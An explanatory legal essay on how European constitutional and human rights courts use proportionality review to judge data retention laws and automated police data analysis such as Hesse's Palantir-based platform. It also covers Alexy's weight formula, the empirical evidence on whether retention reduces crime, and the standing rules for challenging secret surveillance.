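# Can courts limit AI-enabled state surveillance through proportionality review?

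## Surveillance laws, the courts that review them, and automated analysis

Surveillance laws set out when police and intelligence services may gather information about people, how long it must be kept, and who may use it. In Europe, people who think such a law goes too far can often get a court to examine it. The court mainly uses proportionality review, which checks whether a law that limits a right pursues a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, goes no further than necessary, and does no more harm to rights than its benefits justify. European courts have struck down surveillance laws in this way for more than fifteen years, and governments have often passed new versions.

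Belgium is on its third data retention law. In June 2015 its Constitutional Court annulled the first, which obliged telecom and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications for possible later use by the state. Parliament passed a replacement in 2016 (Cour constitutionnelle, *La conservation des données électroniques*, 2018), and the court annulled the core of that law on 22 April 2021 (Cour constitutionnelle, 2021). Ministers said that the court had now clarified the conditions and that a new scheme would soon go to parliament (news.belgium.be, 2021). It became law in July 2022. The court has since rejected most of the objections to this third law, but it sent questions about parts of it to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law. The CJEU had still not ruled when two digital rights campaigners wrote about the case on 20 November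 2026 (Berthélémy and Lund, *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, 2026).

### Collection, storage, access and analysis

Surveillance has four stages, and a law can regulate each separately. Collection is the initial capture of data, for example when a phone network logs a call, an officer copies the contents of a seized phone, or an intelligence service taps a cable. Storage is keeping the data. Access is when an authority obtains stored data, for example by asking a phone company for one customer's call records, as a prosecutor might. Analysis is whatever the authority then does to learn from the data.

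Different bodies often handle different stages of surveillance. The Belgian law of 2016 required private companies to store all residents' communications data for 12 months, and judicial authorities, police and intelligence services could obtain it under certain conditions, according to *Belgium / Constitutional Court / 57/2021*, a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

The division matters legally because each stage can be a separate interference, meaning a state act that limits a protected right. The more serious the interference, the stronger the justification it needs. In 2016 the Belgian parliament kept the general duty to store data and tightened the rules on access, believing that this met the CJEU's objections. But the CJEU treats storage and access as separate interferences, and as Berthélémy and Lund explain, storage is an interference whether or not anyone ever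 looks at the data. Good rules on access therefore could not justify a storage duty that covered everyone.

### What the data are, and whose

The content of a communication is what people say or write in it. Metadata record who communicated with whom, when, for how long and from where. EU lawyers usually call them "traffic and location data". Authorities also use subscriber details and internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a briefing for the European Parliament by González Vidal and Mildebrath, groups these and metadata together as non-content data.

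The records are detailed. González Vidal and Mildebrath reproduce figures from a 2020 study for the European Commission on ten member states. In all ten, the stored data included the date, time and duration of a communication and the location where it began. In eight, the data also included missed calls, and in six, the location where the communication ended.

Metadata can reveal private matters even without the content of a communication. A year of location records can show where a person sleeps, works and worships, and a list of calls can show that someone contacted a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer. Metadata also come in standard fields, such as a number, a time or a phone mast, so a computer can sort and compare them without analysing what anyone said. The campaign network EDRi, in *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), calls metadata "the bedrock of modern state surveillance". Courts do not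 treat all non-content data alike. The CJEU considers how sensitive the data are and whether someone could use them to build a precise profile of a person, so it treats a customer's name and address as much less serious than a record of that customer's movements.

Surveillance measures also differ in how many people they reach. A targeted measure is limited, for example to a named suspect, a period or an area. One such measure is the "quick freeze", under which companies preserve data only once there is a suspicion. General and indiscriminate retention covers practically everyone, without any link to a suspicion or threat. Intelligence services do something similar through bulk interception, in which they collect large streams of communications and then filter and search them.

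Targeted data storage can be hard to distinguish from general storage. Belgium's 2022 law requires storage in five types of geographical zone, chosen by criteria such as the serious crime rate or threat level. In *La Cour rejette en partie les recours contre la nouvelle loi* (2024), Belgium's Cour constitutionnelle accepted that the zones might cover all or much of the country, but upheld the scheme because it found the criteria relevant and the legislature's choice limited to what was strictly necessary. Berthélémy and Lund call the scheme targeted in name only. The CJEU will not settle that disagreement in the pending case, since the Belgian court did not ask about the zones.

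### Three kinds of court

National constitutional courts have the most direct power over a national law. Belgium's can annul a statute, declare it unconstitutional or suspend it. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared a Hamburg police rule void but let a nearly identical rule in the state of Hesse continue for some months under conditions it set.

These courts apply their national constitutions. In Germany, the right that matters most here is informational self-determination, roughly a person's right to decide who may have and use information about them. German judges derive it from two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protect the free development of the personality and human dignity.

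The CJEU, in Luxembourg, applies EU law, including the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life and communications, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information. Surveillance can affect Article 11 rights because people who know that somebody is logging their contacts may hesitate to call a journalist. The CJEU can declare an EU act invalid, as it did in 2014 with the Data Retention Directive, which had required member states to impose storage duties.

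The CJEU cannot annul a national statute. A national court refers a question, the CJEU interprets EU law, and the case goes back to the national court. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), a press release on the Belgian case, explains that the national court decides the dispute but must follow the ruling, as must any other national court facing a similar issue. In practice this can come close to annulment, because a national court may not apply a national rule that conflicts with EU law.

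The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom and Turkey. It is not an EU court. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A state may interfere with these only if its law provides for the interference and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as national security or the prevention of crime. The ECtHR decides whether the state has breached the Convention and can award compensation. International law then requires the state to comply, and a committee representing the member governments supervises compliance. But the offending statute stays in force until a domestic authority repeals it or sets it aside.

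The three systems overlap a good deal. The challengers of Belgium's 2016 law invoked the Belgian constitution, the EU Charter and Article 8 of the Convention together. The Belgian court waited for the CJEU to rule on general retention, adopted its standard, and then annulled the law, which the CJEU had no power to do.

### What analysis software does

Most of these disputes concern the data that phone companies store, but the German judgment of 2023 concerned what the police may do with data they already hold.

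Police records tend to be kept in many separate systems. When Hesse wrote its law in 2018, the drafters argued that signs of danger went unnoticed because the state's databases worked independently, each with its own users and purposes. They cited the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group, as a case in which information had not been shared. To address this problem, Hesse had already bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, in 2017. The police ran it under the name hessenDATA.

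The platform first links data from different sources. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, hessenDATA drew automatically on three databases: one of law enforcement records, one for managing cases of every kind, and one of data stored for possible future investigations. It also used telephone traffic data, including lists of the phones that had been near a given mast, and material from seized phones and internal police messages. Software of this kind looks for entries that refer to the same person, number, address or car, and joins them. The CCC, a German hackers' association that gave expert evidence in the case, describes the result as a new database, which the software re-analyses whenever something in the system changes.

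Suppose a burglary file contains a neighbour's phone number, and phone mast records in an unrelated drugs inquiry include the same number. If the files were in separate systems, an officer would have to suspect a connection before looking for one. A linked database connects the neighbour to the drugs inquiry before anyone suspects a link.

An officer can then search for every person, vehicle and address connected with a name, and for everything connected with those. Officers can also run an open search, which doesn't need a suspect as its starting point. The software looks for statistical oddities in the data, and the officer decides afterwards what they might mean. Hesse's police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it.

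Software can also score people by comparing their records with patterns from past cases and estimating, say, how likely someone is to commit a violent offence. Nothing in the judgment shows that hessenDATA did this. But the Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that the statute's wording was broad enough to cover self-learning systems and predictions about how dangerous particular people are. The judges reviewed the power as written, although they acknowledged that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

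The newest function is reading, done by a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can summarise, translate and answer questions about documents it has never seen. It can turn ten thousand seized chat messages into a page on who seems to owe money to whom. Content used to be harder to exploit than metadata, because a person had to read it or listen to it, while computers could process metadata from the start. Language models remove much of that difference. They can also leave out the message that clears someone, or misread a joke, and an officer who sees only the summary will not know. Trapp (2026), in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, asks what changes once software helps determine what the state sees and where it directs its attention.

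Governments want to expand automated analysis. The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (1 May 2026), would let the Federal Criminal Police Office merge the data it may lawfully access, find and classify links between people, places and events, discard irrelevant information, weight search criteria and run statistical analyses. The bill forbids automated decisions that rest on the analysis alone and directly harm the person concerned. It deliberately does not specify a technology or product, which leaves the choice of software to the police.

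*Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog, argues that such platforms shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to the private firms that supply them.

### Rules made for a slower state

For decades, a shortage of staff helped protect privacy because an agency could hold far more data than its people could read. Goll (2024) writes in *Algorithmische Aufklärung* that limited personnel had been the main limit on intelligence services' ability to evaluate large amounts of data, and that automated tools are meant to overcome it.

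The Federal Constitutional Court saw the same problem in German law, which had relied on purpose limitation, the rule that an authority may use data collected for one purpose for another only under set conditions. The court observed that this rule dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, so their working hours limited what the police could find out. It accepted that removing this limit is a legitimate aim because it makes the police more effective. But it also held that powerful analysis can burden people more heavily than the original collection did, and that purpose limitation alone may then be too weak, so analysis needs its own justification.

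The limits the CJEU has developed since 2014 mostly govern which data companies may store, for how long, and who may then obtain them, although the court does judge stored data by the profile someone could draw from them. *Eyes Everywhere* (Tuchtfeld, Risini and Gašperin Wischhoff, 2025) reports criticism from the legal scholar Marcin Rojszczak, who finds that the court has said too little about how the collection of less sensitive data relates to what the state later does with them. He expects more litigation as a result.

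The question is whether limits that mainly govern data collection can still restrain a state whose power grows through analysis. Hesse's 2018 law applied to data that the police had already lawfully obtained, yet the judges read it as allowing them to create comprehensive profiles of people with a single click.

In the pending Belgian case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar concluded on 3 September 2026 that the Belgian rules are incompatible with EU law. An Advocate General proposes a solution to the CJEU, but the court is not bound by it. He also suggested that general and indiscriminate retention could be lawful for a wider range of purposes, including fighting crime, if strict technical arrangements kept the categories of data apart and prevented anyone from combining them. If the judges agree, companies could store nearly everyone's records, and people's privacy would depend on preventing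 the state from combining them.

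## How the proportionality test works

Szpunar made a proportionality argument in the Belgian case when he suggested that the less the state can learn about people from stored records, the less important the aim needs to be to justify storing them. To reach conclusions like this, courts first check the law's wording and then ask the four questions of proportionality review in a fixed order, and the law must pass every step.

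### The steps in order

In the check on wording, courts decide whether the law authorises the interference clearly enough. They read its text together with any published rules and court decisions that narrow it. Together, these must let people work out when the authorities may watch them and must set real limits on officials. In *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984), the ECtHR ruled against British phone tapping because English law left the limits of the power obscure. Surveillance laws still fail this check fairly often. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2013), for example, Germany's constitutional court found that the statute governing a counter-terrorism database shared by police and intelligence services did not define precisely enough which authorities could take part.

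Governments can easily show a legitimate aim. Article 8 of the Convention lists acceptable aims, and the EU Charter accepts any objective of general interest that the EU recognises. Judges rarely need more than the statute's stated purpose, and surveillance laws almost never fail this step. The aim still matters later, when judges weigh it against the intrusion. A government that can plausibly invoke terrorism can justify more intrusive surveillance than one that invokes shoplifting.

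A measure is suitable if it can help to achieve its aim, even if it does not work every time. Measures rarely fail this part of the test either. When the CJEU reviewed the Data Retention Directive in 2014, it accepted that stored records were useful to investigators, even though criminals could switch to means of communication the directive did not cover.

A measure is necessary if no milder one would be equally effective. Equal effectiveness is hard for challengers to show. Quick freeze spares people who are not under suspicion, but it cannot recover records that a company has already deleted, so a government can nearly always reply that it achieves less. In a 2016 case on the covert powers of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the constitutional court saw no milder means that would reveal as much about international terrorism. Graulich (2016), in *Polizeiliche Gefahrenabwehr mit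 heimlichen Überwachungsmaßnahmen*, notes that each individual use of the powers must still be suitable and necessary. The test therefore applies to both the statute and what an officer does under it.

Balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense, compares a measure's harm to rights with its benefit. Judges look at how many people the measure affects, how much it reveals, whether it is secret, what danger it addresses and which safeguards surround it. German surveillance laws usually fail at this step. In the 2023 case on police data analysis, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the software's aim, suitability and necessity, and objected only that the police could use it without an identifiable danger. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis* (Brodowski, 2024) puts a plus sign beside each of the first three steps and a question mark beside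 the fourth, and calls the balancing test ambiguous.

### The essence of a right

Article 52 of the EU Charter also requires any restriction to respect the "essence" of the right. A law that destroys the essence is invalid without any weighing, however much good it does.

The CJEU has used this limit sparingly. In 2014 it found that the Data Retention Directive left the essence of privacy intact, because the directive did not let authorities learn the content of communications. A year later, in *Schrems*, a case about the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States, it held that generalised access to content would compromise the essence. This distinction between content and metadata is easy to apply but hard to defend, because metadata can allow very precise conclusions about people's private lives, as the court acknowledged in the 2014 judgment.

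German law has a comparable limit, the "core area of private life", which includes intimate conversations at home. The police may not use such material even to solve a murder. Most surveillance disputes fall outside these protected areas, so their outcome depends on necessity and balancing.

### Alexy's weight formula

Critics often call balancing guesswork. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, tried to show that it has a rational structure, and in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) he expressed that structure as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

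W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The numerator represents the right that the law limits, and the denominator represents the aim it serves. I₁ is the seriousness of the interference, and I₂ is how much the aim would suffer if the state did not interfere. A is the abstract weight of each principle, independent of the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. The right prevails if W is above 1, and the measure is justified if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

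Alexy grades seriousness and abstract weight as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. The values double so that resistance to an interference grows faster as the interference becomes more severe. Reliability is 1 if an assumption is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false.

Suppose a law makes phone companies store everyone's location data for a year. The interference with privacy is serious (4). If we give privacy a moderate abstract weight (2) and treat the interference as certain (1), since the law requires the storage, the privacy side comes to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8.

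The government first justifies the law as a way to fight theft. Property gets the same abstract weight as privacy. The police can investigate most thefts without a year of records of everyone's movements, so the loss from not having the data is light. It is plausible that the data would help. If the government instead justifies the law as a way to fight terrorism, the potential loss is serious, and life has a higher abstract weight than privacy.

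| Aim and assumptions | Privacy side | Security side | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light benefit, plausible | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 2 × ½ = 1 | 8 |
| Theft, moderate benefit, certain | 8 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 |
| Terrorism, serious benefit, not evidently false | 8 | 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 | 2 |
| Terrorism, serious benefit, plausible | 8 | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | 1 |
| Terrorism, serious benefit, certain | 8 | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | ½ |

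Fighting theft cannot justify the law, even on generous assumptions. If the aim is to fight terrorism, the outcome depends entirely on how sure the judges are that the data would help. As their confidence rises, the law goes from unlawful, to a matter for parliament, to lawful. The CJEU reaches broadly similar results without assigning numbers. It forbids general retention of location data for fighting crime, but allows it for a limited time against a genuine threat to national security.

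European courts do not calculate like this, and another judge could reject the numbers chosen above. The scale also has no obvious way to account for the number of people affected. A year of location records might be a moderate burden on one person, but it is unclear whether the same burden on eighty million people is still moderate. German judges treat an interference as more serious when it affects more innocent people, which is sensible, but a judge has to make that adjustment before filling in the formula. The formula does help separate disagreements about how much privacy matters from disagreements about whether retention works.

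### How strict the three systems are

German judges give the legislature considerable leeway on factual questions, including whether a power will help and whether an alternative would work equally well. They are much stricter about balancing, and have developed detailed requirements for what danger must exist and what data officers may use.

The CJEU considers many of the same issues one step earlier, under necessity. It allows an interference with privacy only where it is "strictly necessary", and its necessity test covers more than whether a less intrusive alternative exists. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) explains why the 2006 directive failed this test. The directive required storage of data without limiting it to a particular time, place or person, put too few limits on access and later use, and set a storage period of six to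 24 months without distinguishing between types of data. A German court would discuss most of those defects under balancing. The CJEU also held in 2014 that the seriousness of the interference reduced the EU legislature's discretion, so the court's review had to be strict.

The ECtHR asks whether an interference is "necessary in a democratic society". This requires a pressing social need, but the court allows governments a "margin of appreciation", a range within which it accepts their judgement. In cases on secret surveillance, it often examines legality and necessity together, asking whether the safeguards as a whole protect people against abuse. This leaves states more freedom over which powers to have than over how to control them. The court can rule against a government because no independent body authorised the surveillance, without finding that the surveillance was pointless.

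Several governments consider the CJEU's version of the test too strict. In 2025 talks recorded by the Council of the EU, some wanted necessity and proportionality reassessed in light of new technology and new forms of crime. Many argued that only rules on access and other safeguards could usefully make retention proportionate. The CJEU has rejected that argument before because it treats storage as an interference in itself. The judges also had information about police work. About 20 member states had explained their operational needs to the court in its most important retention cases, according to a 2023 French Senate report cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*.

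### Facts that the government holds

Whether a milder measure would work as well depends on facts that are mostly in police files, which challengers cannot inspect. In the 2023 German case, the state governments themselves described the growing volume of data and called automated analysis essential, and the judges largely accepted their description.

A proper comparison would require counting the investigations in which police wanted old records, the share in which those records were gone, and the share solved anyway with other evidence. States have seldom kept such statistics. According to a 2020 study for the European Commission, which Mildebrath and González Vidal quote, law enforcement bodies could not provide "precise and reliable statistics" on how often such data had been decisive. More broadly, reliable figures on how many surveillance measures the authorities carry out are often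 missing, according to a 2025 article in the EU criminal law journal eucrim on the "Surveillance Barometer", a German project that tries to measure the total burden of surveillance on citizens.

Governments tend to cite individual cases when other evidence is missing. In a summary of his institute's research for the Bundestag, the criminologist Hans-Jörg Albrecht explains that such a case would have to show that the records existed, that they produced a lead, and that the lead pointed to an identifiable person. The case must also be typical of a group of serious offences. Albrecht (2012) says in *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* that case studies therefore rarely establish more than plausibility.

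Under Alexy's rule, the more serious the interference, the more certain its factual basis must be. Courts have not applied this rule consistently. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), the ECtHR said it had "no doubt" that tracing telecommunications traffic could be of considerable importance for law enforcement, but conceded that no empirical data had demonstrated this. In Alexy's terms, the court treated the claim's reliability as close to 1 without evidence. Slovenia still lost, because its law had required everyone's data to be stored without adequate limits.

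The same problem has come up again in Germany. In June 2026, the Bundestag received a government bill that would make internet providers record which customer used which IP address and keep the records for three months (Nicolas, *Bundesregierung*, 2026). Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a committee hearing on 7 October (Bundestag, *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung*, 2026). It was apparently still pending on 16 November, when the Piratenpartei urged members of the Bundestag to reject it in favour of quick freeze (*Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026). Nobody knows how many cases each approach would solve, which makes it much harder to choose between them.

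### Whether retention helps to solve crime

Germany offers something close to a natural experiment, because its data retention law took effect in 2008 and the constitutional court annulled it on 2 March 2010. At the justice ministry's request, the Federal Office of Justice then commissioned a study of what the police had lost. For that study, *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung?*, Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues (2011) interviewed investigators, prosecutors and judges, reanalysed earlier data on requests for records, and examined clear-up rates, the share of recorded offences that the police count as solved. They also compared Germany with Austria and with Switzerland, where retention had existed for about ten years.

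The study, whose conclusions are available in English (Max-Planck-Institut 2022), covers clear-up rates from 1987 to 2010. The loss of data retention produced no visible change in these rates for any of the offences examined. Rates in 2008, when stored data were generally available, looked no different from those in the surrounding years. Switzerland did not solve systematically more crime than Germany. The researchers also found no evidence that retained data had prevented a terrorist attack in recent years.

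They looked separately at six murders that the Federal Criminal Police Office had listed to show the damage. Three had led to convictions within twelve months, and Albrecht says traffic data could not have been decisive in any of them.

These results are weaker evidence than opponents of retention often suggest. Police record so many offences that a few hundred more unsolved cases would barely change the national clear-up rate, and Albrecht says that only a drastic collapse would have been visible in the data. The court had also already restricted access to stored data before the annulment, through temporary orders issued while it considered the case. The study is good evidence against a large effect on overall clear-up rates, but it cannot rule out that retention matters a great deal for a small number of serious investigations.

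Investigators told the researchers that nothing could replace old records once companies had deleted them, and they considered quick freeze inadequate. They said the gap was worst for internet crime, where an IP address may be the only lead. One compared the internet to road traffic without licence plates. Police also reported at least two cases in which they said they could not avert a concrete threat to someone's life because their requests for data had been refused.

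Investigators also complained that without call records to narrow down suspects, they might tap more phones. This complicates the privacy argument, because listening to calls is normally more intrusive than reading a list of numbers. The researchers could not quantify any increase in phone tapping.

The study soon caused a political dispute. *Der Spiegel*, a news magazine, suggested that the ministry had got the report it wanted. The SPD-Fraktion, the Social Democrats' group in the Bundestag, said the study had no scientific content. The Max-Planck-Institut (2012) replied that the findings had never been in dispute. It said its disagreement with the Federal Office of Justice concerned an analysis of abandoned cases, which the contract required but which was missing because state justice departments could not support it in time. Albrecht does not seem to have been campaigning against retention,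 since according to the SPD-Fraktion he told the legal affairs committee that Germany urgently needed a retention law.

The quality of national statistics limited later attempts to compare countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *General data retention effects on crime* (2020) collected clear-up rates from the member states that published them and could not establish any direct correlation between those rates and retention laws. It warned readers to use the figures only for trends within a country.

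The strongest evidence in favour of data retention comes from a recent study, Maennig and Wilhelm's *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (2023), which covers crime in 147 regions of 12 European countries between 2000 and 2019. Countries introduced and cancelled their retention laws at different times, so the two economists could compare the change in crime after a law started with the change over the same period in regions that did not yet have one. They adjusted for income, unemployment, age, education and population density.

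Total crime was 8.3% lower two years after countries introduced a retention law and 9.7% lower after three. When countries cancelled retention, crime rose by 2% in the first year and by about 4% afterwards. Property crime followed a similar pattern. Violent crime did not fall significantly, but the study does not interpret its violent crime figures for the introduction of retention because the regions being compared had already begun to diverge.

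There are good reasons to be cautious about the 8.3% estimate. A more common statistical method gave the opposite sign, with crime rising slightly after retention began. The authors regard that result as biased because the method can go wrong when laws start at different times and have different effects in different places, a recognised problem that their chosen method was designed to avoid. But their 8.3% estimate comes from a model that includes linear time trends, and they report in an appendix that removing these trends roughly halves the two-year effect, to 4.1%. They also calculate their margins of error by region, although retention laws change for whole countries at once. With only 12 countries, the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

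The University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), a newer version of the study, covers 11 countries. It reports that property crime fell by 7 to 8% after two years, while clear-up rates rose only slightly. The paper attributes most of the fall to deterrence and says the effect may fade as offenders adapt. This is compatible with the German study because Albrecht and colleagues mainly asked whether police solved a larger share of crimes, whereas deterrence would reduce the number of crimes.

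EDRi's *Joint civil society response to the Commission's call for evidence*, by contrast, maintained that there was still no scientifically proven link between indiscriminate retention and crime or clear-up rates. The link remains unproven, but there is now some evidence for it.

Governments have the best evidence that retention reduces theft and fraud, but in the worked example, fighting those crimes cannot justify storing everyone's movements even if the benefit is moderate and certain. Fighting terrorism could justify it, but neither study found a demonstrated benefit there, and Maennig and Wilhelm did not measure terrorism. If retention deters crime because people feel watched, the law-abiding majority may feel watched too, and the CJEU has counted the feeling of constant surveillance among the harms.

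### Can rights and security share a scale?

Some critics think that better evidence would not fix balancing. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional scholar, argued in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that the test reduces rights to interests and relies on a common measure that does not exist. Privacy and physical safety, for example, have no shared unit. The American judge Antonin Scalia likened such comparisons to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Tsakyrakis also argued that the language of weights hides the moral argument judges should make openly, including why a person should have to give up a right because others would benefit.

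Alexy answers that judges compare how serious the loss on each side is from the standpoint of the constitution, so they don't need to compare privacy with safety directly. In his favourite example, making cigarette companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their business, while the health risks of smoking are serious. People can agree on that without sharing a theory of value. Another defender, Kai Möller, argued in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012) that balancing can simply mean moral reasoning about which claim deserves priority.

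Francisco Urbina rejects both defences in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017). He argues that if the test is meant to maximise something, it needs a common measure, and none exists. If it is open-ended moral reasoning, he argues, it gives judges almost no legal guidance, and people cannot know in advance what the state may do to them.

Alexy seems right about clear cases, such as retaining data for a year to catch thieves. Urbina's objection is stronger when the privacy loss and the security need are both serious, as with terrorism, because very different losses then get the same grade on the three-step scale. Courts partly answer his objection by turning the balance into rules. An officer cannot weigh privacy against security before each search, but can check whether a judge has signed an order or whether the facts indicate a danger to life.

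### Conditions instead of bans

Those rules lead to another complaint, that courts approve surveillance as long as it comes with the right paperwork. The German civil liberties group Humanistische Union makes this complaint in the title of its article *Was Karlsruhe nicht verbietet, macht Berlin nur dreister*, which means roughly that whatever the constitutional court in Karlsruhe does not forbid makes the government in Berlin bolder. The article mocks the court's "yes, however" case law as a waltz step, citing the 2013 database decision, in which the judges accepted the basic structure but faulted many details.

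In 2023, the court required the legislature to correct the law on police data analysis on grounds of proportionality, but did not reject such analysis altogether. The legal scholar Michael Bäuerle writes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026) that this approach matched almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies.

Bäuerle's point is that the judges let the state keep this type of power in some form. He is not saying that the court upheld these laws, since by his account legislators had to repair them. The number is also not a success rate, because he does not compare these decisions with all the cases people brought.

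Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has found fault with surveillance laws while allowing the surveillance to continue. In 2013 it let a counter-terrorism database stay in operation under conditions and set a deadline of the end of 2014 for a new law. In 2016 it accepted the federal police's covert powers in principle but criticised how the statute framed them. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2022), it found the rules on data transfers by the domestic intelligence service unconstitutional but left them in force until the end of 2023. Until then, the service could pass on secretly gathered personal data only to protect interests of outstanding importance, which for criminal cases meant particularly serious offences.

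Even when a court accepts a surveillance power in principle, demanding conditions may keep it from being used for years. In another "yes, however" ruling, the court annulled the retention law in 2010 but said that six months' storage could be constitutional with strict safeguards. According to Maennig and Wilhelm, no German data had been retained since. Politics and later EU case law had much to do with this, so the court's conditions were not the only cause.

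Proportionality can also produce a near-ban. The CJEU used the same test to prohibit general retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, regardless of a state's rules on access. So the German pattern comes from how German judges use the test, particularly their readiness to accept the government's case on necessity. Once they agree that nothing milder would work as well, only balancing remains, and at that step it is natural to require a higher threshold or a narrower set of data.

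When a court sets conditions for surveillance, legislatures can be expected to use them as a guide for writing new laws. Bäuerle reports that after the 2023 ruling, Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws, and many bills to allow the same kind of analysis followed at the federal and state levels.

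## How a surveillance law reaches a court

These new laws stay in force unless someone challenges them. European judges generally cannot review a statute on their own initiative. A person, company or association has to bring a case, and usually has to show that the law affects them. This is hard to show when surveillance is secret, because people whose phones the police tap don't know about it, and people who suspect it cannot prove it.

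### Suing without proof

In the 1970s, five German lawyers challenged a 1968 act that let the authorities open letters and listen to calls, in some cases without ever telling the people concerned. The German government asked the European Court of Human Rights to dismiss the case as hypothetical, and its representative said that the authorities had never put any of the five under surveillance. In *Klass v Germany* (1978), the court let them sue anyway. It reasoned that Article 8 would be worth little if people lost its protection simply because the state kept the surveillance secret. It also held that the threat of surveillance restricts free communication for everyone who uses the post or telephone, so the act interfered even with the rights of people who were not under surveillance. The lawyers still lost, because the judges considered the German safeguards adequate.

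The Strasbourg court did not apply this rule consistently. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2015) describes a second line of cases, more favourable to governments, in which applicants had to show a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services had intercepted their communications. The court settled the matter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, who ran a publishing company, objected to a system that gave the Russian security services direct access to mobile phone networks, but he had no evidence that they had listened to his calls.

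The Strasbourg court now asks first whether the law could affect the applicant, either because it targets a group the applicant belongs to or because it covers every user of a service. It then asks whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective remedy in their own country. If there is no such remedy, as in Russia, the applicant does not need to show any personal risk. If there is one, the applicant must show that something about their own situation puts them potentially at risk, which makes states with effective remedies harder to sue.

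The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). It ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue because they had not shown that interception of their communications was "certainly impending".

Germany's constitutional court normally requires complainants to challenge a specific act by an authority, but since 1970 it has allowed people who will never learn of such an act to complain directly about the statute. They must show "some probability" that measures under the law will affect them, but they don't have to accuse themselves of a crime to do so. *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024), a complaint against Hesse's revised analysis law, applies this test to six people, including two defence lawyers, a journalist and a member of the football fan scene. The police consider some of the lawyers' clients dangerous,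 so having a number saved in a client's phone could be enough to bring a lawyer into an analysis.

Automated analysis makes this part of a case easier, because the court treats it as an interference with the rights of everyone whose personal data the software uses. But the analysis is harder to notice than a house search, and according to the complaint, Hesse's law does not require the police to tell anyone afterwards.

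### Routes and deadlines

A direct complaint against a German statute must be filed within a year of the statute taking effect. Hesse's revised law took effect on 12 July 2023, and the complaint against it is dated 21 June 2024, three weeks before the deadline. Anyone who misses the deadline generally has to wait for a specific measure against them and challenge that in the lower courts first. This rule works poorly for software, because if a broadly worded law lets the police add a powerful new function in its third year, the period for a direct complaint has already passed.

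Belgium gives challengers only six months from a law's publication, but an association can bring a case if the law affects the cause it was founded to defend. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged a passenger data law this way. The law required airlines and other carriers to hand over travellers' booking details, which a government unit then screened for signs of risk. Forget (2025), in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, describes how the case moved between two courts. The group filed on 24 July 2017, one day before the deadline. The Belgian Constitutional Court sent ten questions to the CJEU in October 2019, received answers in June 2022, and gave its final judgment in October 2023. The case took more than six years, less than half of which was spent at the CJEU.

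Private parties can rarely challenge EU legislation directly, so most surveillance cases reach the CJEU when a national court refers a question to it. Lower courts can usually choose whether to refer, but courts of last instance generally must if the answer matters to the case and isn't already clear.

Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must first use the effective remedies in their own country. They must then apply within four months of the final national decision. Until 2022, the limit was six months.

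In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal has heard complaints about the intelligence agencies since 2000. It can read secret files and decide cases on assumed facts, ruling on whether an alleged practice would be lawful without requiring the government to confirm that it exists. In 2015 it found that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, had kept emails of Amnesty International for longer than its internal rules allowed, which Amnesty could hardly have discovered through an ordinary court.

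The tribunal's secrecy also puts complainants at a disadvantage. It can hear evidence without them present, and those who lose learn only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they cannot tell whether the agencies watched them lawfully or not at all. Until the end of 2018 they also had no right of appeal. Brexit ended the tribunal's power to refer questions to the CJEU, which it had used in a case brought by the London group Privacy International.

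### Objections the judges did not hear

Even when a complaint succeeds, the court may review only part of the law. In 2023 the German court examined only one issue in the Hesse and Hamburg laws, the threshold for analysing data to prevent crime. It held the other challenges inadmissible, including whether the laws had adequate transparency rules, respected purpose limitation, and contained sufficient safeguards for self-learning systems.

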